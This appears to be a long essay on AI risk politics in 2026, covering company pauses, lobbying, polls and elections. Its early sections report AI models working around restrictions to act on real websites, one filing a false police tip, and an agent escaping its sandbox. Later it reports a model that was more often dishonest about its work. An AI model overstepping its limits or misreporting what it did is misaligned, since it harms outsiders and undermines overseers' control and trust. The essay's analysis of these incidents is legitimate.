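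Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed the incidents on a misunderstanding with a testing partner. The test instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had left the connection open. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one model then uploaded harmful software to a public library of programs, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

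These incidents are weaker evidence of misalignment than OpenAI's, because Claude was carrying out an attack the test called for and had reason to think it was in a simulation. They are better evidence that a company can go months without noticing what its systems are doing.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported more incidents in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. This time, Claude had usually met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping, so a faulty internet connection could not fully explain the incidents. In July, one of the company's models had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic took about two months to discover and report it. Fortune reported that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

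A false murder tip is easier to picture than a stolen password, and the police had good reason to be angry. But the tip did little damage and sounds faintly absurd, much as Gwern expects an early warning to look. Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal, though it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Testing without the internet was a real sacrifice, since it made the tests less like the work that people use AI for. It shows that the company not only believed in the problem but also gave it some priority. But the company was trying to test Claude without harming outsiders, and people could accept its solution without thinking that their own survival was at stake.

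## Does profit from AI delay recognition?

Anthropic could stop testing its models on the live internet without losing customers, but it would risk losing some if it held back its next model, because rivals would keep improving theirs. Profit could delay recognition in four ways. Some people gain from AI now, while everyone would share the loss later. People who profit may discount unwelcome evidence. Companies may lobby against restrictions. And the more a society relies on AI, the more it would have to give up to stop using it.

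### Gains now, losses later

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls building AI data centers the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend around $650 billion combined that year, mostly on chips and data centers. Anthropic's plans to go public showed $518 billion in projected spending, according to a headline in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). By Axios' figures, roughly 40% of the stock market depends on investors' hopes for AI, and a third of American wealth is in the same shares, so many people outside the AI industry have a financial stake in the outcome.

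Someone who owns a thousandth of an AI company is entitled to a thousandth of its profits, but if AI killed everyone, they would lose one life, the same as everybody else. If they plan to sell their share in two years, a catastrophe ten years from now would not affect the price they get.

Some investors sell when they hear talk of restraint. After Dario Amodei and other chief executives called for a slowdown in September, share prices fell, as Business Today's *Machine vs. man* reports. On November 30, Amodei published a second essay on the subject, 4,000 words about keeping AI under control, and the shares of Salesforce, Adobe and Workday dropped that day. But according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), investors were reacting to a passage about how Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own.

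### Reading the evidence with money at stake

In an experiment in the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file on a motorcycle accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement, one for the injured rider and one for the driver. When both knew their side before reading the file, 28% of the pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Having a side apparently changes how people take in evidence. Most people at AI companies likewise had a side when they read about the incidents of 2026, because they already had their jobs and shares.

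Many people in the industry are very worried, though they should be less worried than outsiders if this bias were the main influence on them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considers the risk from present models low but puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

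Researchers elsewhere have become more worried too. AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). They answered in December 2024, when AI was already making many of them rich. But only about a tenth of those invited replied, and employees of the leading companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

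If profit distorts judgment inside AI companies, it may do so by convincing people that their own work is good for the world, rather than that there is no danger. Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, says senior people at AI companies see themselves as the good side and think things would go worse if they stopped. Someone who believes this can treat every new warning as another reason to stay ahead.

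Amodei argues that careful work can make the risks very small, and has promised to stop if he ever comes to think that nobody can build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei has to be optimistic, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy, and that he does not explain how he would find out he was wrong. His optimism could be correct even if it is convenient, but the second objection seems to me the right one to press, because a promise to stop means little unless somebody has decided in advance what would trigger it.

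### How the tobacco companies bought time

Tobacco is probably the best-documented case of an industry delaying action on a known harm, because lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal files. In December 1953, after researchers had produced tumors in mice with cigarette tar, the heads of the leading American tobacco companies met in New York. The next month they published a statement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to support research and to put people's health before every other consideration.

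Many of the tobacco industry's own scientists accepted early on that smoking caused cancer, while the companies went on telling the public that nobody had proved it. Smokers wanted to go on smoking, so the companies only had to keep the question open, not convince them that cigarettes were safe. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, but US cigarette sales rose in most years until about 1981. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for half a century.

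Unlike tobacco companies, AI companies have leaders who repeatedly warn the public about the danger. These leaders also have a stronger reason to care about it, since a tobacco executive could choose not to smoke but nobody can opt out of human extinction. AI resembles cigarettes in that the profit can come long before the harm. Lung cancer usually appears decades after someone starts smoking. Smokers could see what had happened to earlier smokers, but people have no earlier civilization that lost control of its AI to learn from.

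### Lobbying for and against rules

Money from the AI industry funds both sides of the argument about regulation. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor safeguards. Though large for American politics, these sums are small for the industry. The four big technology companies planned to invest about $100 million every 80 minutes in 2026.

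The companies also try to influence which rules governments consider. Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording of an employee petition on slowing AI development while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing the subject with White House officials. On September 29, the leading companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves. By December, eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown, the United States had passed no new law on the matter (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). It is hard to say how much of that delay lobbyists caused. President Trump opposed a slowdown for his own reasons, chiefly competition with China.

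### Relying on AI

People who own no shares also depend on AI investment. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up only about 4% of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. This does not mean that growth would have been near zero without AI, because the category includes much besides AI and some of the money and electricity would have gone to other uses. But a government that suddenly stopped data center construction would probably see the effect in the next economic figures. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* still described data center investment as a boost to the economy.

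AI companies may find it hardest to do without AI. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, and the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August 2026, according to PYMNTS. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that this delegation is speeding up the company's work. A company that gave it up would therefore fall behind one that did not.

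Safety work increasingly depends on AI too. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). An order to switch off the most capable systems would then also switch off the models providing security, and an executive could honestly say that stopping was dangerous.

### What a pause would be worth to a country

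We can check whether these costs are large enough to explain why a country would not act. A pause pays if

reduction in risk × value of survival > cost of the pause

Suppose pausing AI development would cost a country 3% of a year's income, and the country values its survival at 50 years' income. That valuation is reasonable, since US government agencies usually value preventing a single death at more than $10 million, which is over a century of average income. The pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.03 ÷ 50 = 0.0006, or 0.06 percentage points. A politician who looks only four years ahead would value survival at four years' income, which would raise the threshold to 0.03 ÷ 4 = 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points.

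| Cost of the pause | Threshold if survival is worth 50 years' income | Threshold with a four-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of a year's income | 0.06 points | 0.75 points |
| 10% of a year's income | 0.2 points | 2.5 points |

The second row shows that reliance on AI could more than triple the cost of a pause, but the threshold stays tiny for a country that takes the long view. The country's estimate of the danger matters far more. If it accepted the researchers' median of 10%, a pause costing 3% would need to remove less than a hundredth of the danger to be worthwhile. If it accepted the median skeptic's 0.12% from the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the pause would need to remove half. With a four-year horizon, a country that accepted the skeptic's estimate should never pause, because the whole danger is below the threshold of 0.75 points.

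Postponing the danger is valuable, even if that is all a pause would do, as its critics often say. If a pause delayed a 10% chance of catastrophe by one year, the country would gain an expected tenth of a year's income, over three times what it paid for the pause.

These figures are invented, and a full estimate of the losses from a pause would have to include harms such as delayed medicines. Still, a pause would be worth any plausible loss to a country that really believes the danger is around 10% and thinks a pause would help. So profit alone does not explain why such a country would do nothing. Its leaders must also doubt the danger, think only about the next few years, or fear that a rival would carry on.

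A country is not a single person, so companies that would bear the cost of a measure can and sometimes do block it, even when everyone else would gain. But their lobbyists can rarely win over a legislature by appealing to their clients' profits. They have to argue that the danger is exaggerated or that China will win, so they too rely largely on disbelief and fear.

### Why a company's threshold is far higher

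The same calculation gives a company a much higher threshold. Suppose that pausing alone for a year would cost it a fifth of its value because customers would leave for its rivals. If its owners care only about the company, the most they can lose in a catastrophe is its full value. Pausing is therefore worthwhile for them only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.2 ÷ 1, or 20 percentage points, which is over 300 times the country's threshold.

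The owners would also die in the catastrophe. If they value their own lives at ten times their shares, the threshold falls to 0.2 ÷ 11, or about 1.8 points. But a company that pauses alone may reduce the risk very little, because its rivals keep building. If a pause by all five leading companies would cut the risk by 5 points, and each contributes 1, then pausing alone falls below the threshold and is not in the owners' interest, even if they believe in the danger and want to live.

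If all five companies paused together, they would not lose customers to one another, and the cost to each might fall to a twentieth of its value. The pause would cut the risk by 5 points, well above the threshold of about 0.45. But a company that paused alone would lose customers to the others. The same trap kept the neighbors of a rising power from forming a coalition, and Axios describes the AI companies as caught in it.

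David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, says Anthropic and OpenAI need nobody's permission to slow down. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he told their chief executives, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, to "go ahead" and do it, since their two companies are the frontier. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has also said that the companies could stop on their own if they wanted to, according to Yeni Akit.

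A company that is well ahead can pause for a few weeks without losing many customers, so a short pause might cost it 1% of its value instead of 20%. The calculation therefore predicts that companies that believe in the danger will make short pauses on their own and ask governments to impose longer ones, which is roughly what happened in 2026.

### What the companies stopped

| When in 2026 | What stopped | For how long | What went on |
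|---|---|---|---|
| Announced August 18 | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, though its largest planned run stayed on hold | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Sales of existing models |
| Reported September 28 | OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | For good | Work on later models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November |
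| November | Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Smaller-scale research |

(In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for good results. Pretraining is the earlier and very expensive stage in which it learns from enormous amounts of data.)

OpenAI announced the August pause after the attack on Hugging Face and after early evidence that its upcoming Astra models might have critical hacking abilities. The company wrote that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also began monitoring far more of its models' activity, which it estimated took about 20% as much computing power as the activity itself. A company that cared only about speed would not have wanted to accept these delays or use the extra computing power.

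The September pause followed a smaller incident, in which an agent in training found a gap in its restrictions and sent a question to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI then had other agents look for more gaps, and that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a connection. Training resumed without internet access.

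Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a more expensive decision, because OpenAI had meant to sell the model within weeks. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and was more often dishonest with users about what it had done. But a company also has commercial reasons to withhold such a model. Customers do not want an assistant that lies about its work. Sacks argues that the market already punishes unpredictable models and that a damaging cyberattack would expose the companies to huge lawsuits.

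Anthropic's record is mixed as well. In August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it did not need to pause because its safeguards were good enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. That month, TechRadar complained in *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* that none of the companies calling for a slowdown had named a model it would delay.

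According to Mynavi News, by the end of November Anthropic was holding back pretraining to improve the security and alignment of its next model, had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work, and was moving more than a hundred others. If the improvements are not good enough by January, it plans to wait longer.

### What the employees did

On July 28, a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei. It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* quotes its claim that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace. The letter did not ask anyone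 to slow down yet, so people could sign it and keep training models.

A warning is harder to dismiss when the person giving it has quit a job. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged safety-minded employees to leave the leading companies.

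It is hard to say whether worried employees should leave AI companies. If they leave, the companies lose skilled people and have to explain why. But those who stay will be the least worried, and they will be the first to see the next alarming result. Employees probably have the most influence while they might still leave. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more of its researchers without its August pause. If so, the pause was partly a way to keep staff, and their belief in the danger gave the company a financial reason to act on it.

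In November, Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Many employees who had stayed thought that the most powerful unreleased models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* recounts that some also feared executives would put profit before safety. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* quoted this answer and also reported that Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price.

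That autumn, Cybernews surveyed a wider group of researchers, 103 people who had published or contributed to work on AI, and found similar unease. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems, another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

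With so few respondents, the figures could easily be off by ten percentage points, and people who answer a survey about AI danger may be more worried than those who ignore it. Still, more than half of the respondents wanted less of what they work on, which suggests that income has not kept the profession from seeing the danger.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Amodei's November essay proposed a law for companies at or near the frontier. It would require them to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally, or releasing it. Government agencies or approved outsiders would test the models, independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and regulators could block training or use that failed to meet safety standards. After building a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one.

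The waiting period would limit how quickly a company could produce new generations of AI. If a company needed 120 days to build each new model with the help of the last, a 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 180 days. If AI cut the building time to almost nothing, the company could still produce only about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. The wait would therefore matter most if AI improved itself very quickly, which is when people would most need the time. Anthropic is already testing a 14-day wait, which would allow up to 26 generations a year.

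Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but that the rules would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use.

The charge is reasonable to raise, but it fits only part of the plan. Amodei aimed the rules at companies near the frontier, which would spare most small ones. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had followed the rules, and states to remain free to regulate more strictly in most areas. A company that wanted only a law that suited it probably wouldn't ask for those things. However, an expensive rule can hurt a would-be rival more than it hurts Anthropic, so Amodei could be sincere about a plan that also helps his company.

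Other critics think the plan asks too little. thezvi worries that companies could write risk assessments that satisfy the law without revealing much. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, thinks slowing down is not enough. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because he expects AI to bring great benefits.

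### Did safety come before revenue?

There is some evidence that AI companies are willing to give up or delay profit. OpenAI withdrew a nearly finished product, and both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed work that they expected to make money from. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns, according to Kommersant's *Politico*. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's stricter requirements slow its releases.

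I find the less flattering reading more convincing. The stops lasted between 11 days and a few weeks, apart from those affecting OpenAI's largest training run and a model it soon replaced with a better one. Amodei wrote in his September essay that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Six weeks is about a ninth of a year. Anthropic also went ahead with its share sale in November, which gave it new owners who expect it to grow.

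The companies made sacrifices because people inside them believed in the danger. Profit did not prevent that belief and may not have delayed it much, but it seems to have limited how much anyone was prepared to do about the danger without a guarantee that rivals would do the same.

So far, the stops have been short enough that neither company has lost its place at the front of the industry. Anthropic may face a harder choice in January 2027 if its safeguards are still not good enough and OpenAI has just released a better model. We would learn more from whether Anthropic starts training under those conditions than from anything it did in 2026.

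## Do publics see a threat to survival, and do they act on it?

AI companies asked governments to impose longer pauses than the companies would make on their own, and elected governments are more likely to do that if voters demand it. September 2026 was a good time to poll voters because AI was in the news. A researcher had just publicly resigned from Anthropic, and several chief executives had called for a slowdown. According to The Straits Times, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about the companies' call. At least five pollsters asked about AI that month.

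### What people said they feared

Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico on September 13–15. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

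Europeans and Canadians gave similar answers. Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany). According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), 55% to 65% of respondents in each country saw at least a moderate risk. An average of 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, so Americans were somewhat more pessimistic than the rest.

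When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,202 American adults a similar question on September 24–27, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

People who mainly fear misuse might not support the precautions needed against misaligned AI. They might want stricter limits on who can use AI, or better AI for their own country's defense, and neither would do much about an AI with goals of its own. The questions also don't specify a time frame, so someone who expects a catastrophe in 2030 and someone who expects one in two hundred years can both say they see a significant risk, even though only the first has a reason to hurry.

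Most people wanted AI companies to slow down, but the share depended on the options they were given. The table includes the Associated Press-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

| Poll (September 2026) | What it asked Americans | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 | Pause because AI is good enough, or continue for the benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
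| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to the 20th | Would slowing down be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 | Which of four options should US companies follow? | 47% slow down, 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% too fast, 27% about right |

In the Quinnipiac poll, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop. Politico's poll offered no middle option, and 48% supported a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. So there is a large majority for doing something, but probably not for a moratorium.

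### Three years of the same worry

YouGov has asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Its results suggest that much of the public was worried from the start, so the concern in these polls may not be new.

| Poll | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
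| YouGov, November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| YouGov, March 2025 | 14% | 23% | 37% |
| YouGov, June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% |

The first poll had 20,810 respondents, but the last had only 1,112 and a margin of error of about four points, so the small changes between polls may mean little.

Quinnipiac's question was easier to say yes to, so its 73% does not show a leap from these levels. People can be concerned that AI *could* threaten humanity without being concerned that it *will* end humanity. In August 2023, three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 75% of Democratic and 78% of Republican registered voters told YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023).

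The incidents of 2026 did not obviously change how people felt about AI in their own lives. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in 2025 to 55% in March 2026. In September, after the attack on Hugging Face and the resignations, it was 53%. Belief in the danger was already common in 2023, so anyone who expects humanity to respond once the public believes in it has to explain why so little followed.

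### The parties

Liberals and conservatives have diverged in ways the national totals don't show. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, but only 44% of conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A commenter in a 2023 online discussion, *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, had guessed that the danger would eventually become a liberal issue.

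That guess looks only half right so far. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In each group, 17% thought it almost certain.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how much weight to give AI's risks. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. Harris voters preferred a pause to continued development by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were almost evenly split, 44% to 40%. According to Irtafax, nearly half of Trump voters also thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if it had to take risks to stay ahead.

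Most Republicans accept that AI poses a danger, but many put competition with other countries first. Their views could shift either way. Voters often take their opinions from politicians they trust, and Trump has dismissed the warnings. But the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon headlined the same forum on the dangers of AI in September, so Republicans can still find allies on the right who take the warnings seriously.

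### How high AI ranks

The clearest evidence of how voters prioritize AI comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between May 29 and June 3. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues.

A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably end humanity but left it out of their top two issues. Only about 2% thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, which is about 7% of the voters who expected extinction (2 ÷ 27). Among everyone else, about 5% put AI in their top two (4 ÷ 73), presumably because of jobs, data centers or other concerns. Rounding makes both percentages rough, but voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to put AI in their top two.

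Someone who ranks AI third is not indifferent to it, so "don't care" is too strong. But AI also ranked low on longer lists. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in November's congressional elections, placing it eleventh of 16 issues, far behind the economy at 84%. In July, Pew had asked voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. Fifteen percent named the cost of living and 7% named immigration, but fewer than 4% named AI, which was below the cutoff for the published results.

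AI remained a low priority for voters as the midterm election approached. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Cato Institute, 2026) cites an October New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 1% of voters said AI and data centers would matter most in deciding their vote. It also cites a Gallup poll in which voters ranked AI tenth of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change. The Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank that opposes most AI regulation, but it conducted neither poll.

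The exit polls don't necessarily contradict this, because a voter can have many major factors. In Ohio, 55% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, as did 57% in Texas. Nationally, about nine in ten said the same of government corruption, according to CBS News (2026). When voters had to pick one issue from a list, they chose the economy most often, then the state of democracy.

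Elections are an imperfect measure of how highly voters prioritize AI, though. A voter who is terrified of AI but thinks neither candidate would do anything about it has no reason to let it decide their vote. Many voters may be in this position, since 39% of respondents in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*).

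### What people have done about it

Voters often acted directly where they could, but against data centers. Most of the local ballot measures to restrict them passed in November, including 21 in Ohio. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that big majorities opposed having a new one nearby, as did most Republicans. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas both made data centers central to their campaigns and won.

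This opposition could slow AI development even if nobody involved is thinking about extinction. But people object to data centers largely because of noise, water use and electricity prices. A company could satisfy many of them by building a quieter data center with its own power supply, or by building in another country, and still train the same models. The Cato Institute notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

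Americans used AI more during the same year that many more of them came to expect harm from it. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, more than half used it for research, up from 37% a year earlier, and only 27% had never used it. YouGov (2025) found that the third of Americans who used AI at least weekly thought it would be good for society, by 51% to 27%, while the public as a whole expected the opposite. This may be because using AI makes people like it, or because people who already like it use it more.

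People who keep using AI may still be sincere about the danger. If one person gives up a chatbot, that person has more work to do and AI development goes on as before. The same problem keeps a single company from pausing.

A few people have made real sacrifices, such as the campaigners who went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September 2025. But no AI protest has come close to the size of the one on June 12, 1982, when about a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. In a Politico poll, 17% of Americans said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. If they all meant it, that would be about 45 million people, and one in 45 of them would be enough to match the 1982 crowd.

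### Why the polls may exaggerate

Perhaps many of those 45 million do not really believe it. A second commenter in the 2023 discussion argued that if you ask people about something they have hardly thought about, you get answers that "don't reflect real belief". Such answers change easily and do not affect whom people vote for or trust. Some respondents also click carelessly. In a 2022 American online survey, 12% of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

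People may also say they are worried about almost any threat a pollster mentions. YouGov found in April 2023 that at least four other possible causes of human extinction concerned more Americans than AI did, and presumably most of those concerned carried on with their lives as usual.

People also give up nothing by saying that AI companies should slow down. Some questions did mention a tradeoff. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and 73% told Reuters/Ipsos that safety mattered more than staying ahead of the world. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that majorities in several of the six countries Politico polled would accept falling behind for the sake of safety. But few people would feel a loss if their country fell behind in AI, at least at first. A pause that cost 3%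 of income would take about $2,500 a year from a typical American household. We would learn more about people's resolve by asking whether they would pay that, and more still by seeing how they react when they have to pay it.

Stronger warnings might not help much. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments in which a total of 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them care less about problems such as bias and misinformation. But participants were still much more worried about the immediate harms. The experiments measured what people said they believed just after reading the headlines, and belief is the step that least needs help.

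### Why they may understate what people would do

Public opinion can harden quickly when a danger becomes real. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compares AI to abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. After the Supreme Court ended that right, people who had held a mild opinion for years began to vote on the issue.

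There are hints that AI could follow this pattern. Voters in The Argument's poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but they did not oppose it in software engineering and manufacturing, which have had the most exposure to AI. Prompted answers are weak evidence of what people will do now, but another commenter in 2023 thought they suggested that the public would be extremely worried if AI became a more prominent issue. A government that decided to act would not first have to persuade people that AI was dangerous.

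I find this persuasive for harms that people can feel, such as losing a job, but less reassuring about misaligned AI. The court's decision came on a particular day, everybody knew who had made it, and women in some states lost access to abortion almost immediately. A patient AI would try to avoid causing harm that was so sudden and easy to attribute. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears that it would take a crisis to make voters care.

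### What voters can do when few people decide

Even a public that cared deeply would have only indirect control over AI, since nobody votes on whether OpenAI trains another model. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Sanders' complaint that the public has had "virtually no input" and that a handful of very rich people have made nearly all the decisions. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the people who make these decisions.

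Voters can pressure politicians about an issue only if politicians notice that they care about it. In April 2026, only 6% of senior congressional staff thought AI or data centers would be among voters' three most important issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Staff were about right about voters' priorities, so a member of Congress who relied on their advice could ignore AI without much risk of losing an election.

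A small but determined group can matter more than a large, mildly worried one. If 1% of voters switch from one candidate to the other because of AI, the gap between the candidates changes by two percentage points, enough to decide a close race. They would have to switch in the same direction, though, and so far they have no obvious party to switch to.

The nuclear freeze movement shows how much a mass movement can achieve. In November 1982, voters in eight states approved measures calling for a freeze, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the following May. President Reagan opposed it and kept building nuclear weapons. In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Historians still argue about how much credit the movement deserves. Even if it deserves a lot, the treaty came five years after the New York rally, which took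 place when the movement was already at its height.

The Democrats, whose voters worry more about AI than Republican voters do, won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms, but mainly because of the economy and opposition to Trump. He can veto their bills until January 2029, and voters who become convinced of the danger in 2027 can't elect his successor until November 2028. Until then, voters can make it politically safer to restrict AI, but they have given politicians little reason to fear doing nothing.

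## Would governments and societies unite against the danger or split over it?

Governments sometimes act without waiting for voters when they think their country's survival is at risk. What the American and Chinese governments do about AI depends on whether they fear the AI itself or each other.

### What Washington fears

President Trump has mostly treated China as the threat. In May 2026 he called off signing an executive order on AI because he disliked its text. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, adding that he did not want to do anything that would get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026). The order he eventually signed invited companies to share their best hacking models with the government. In the June executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), he attributed America's lead partly to its refusal to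 stifle the industry with "overly burdensome regulation".

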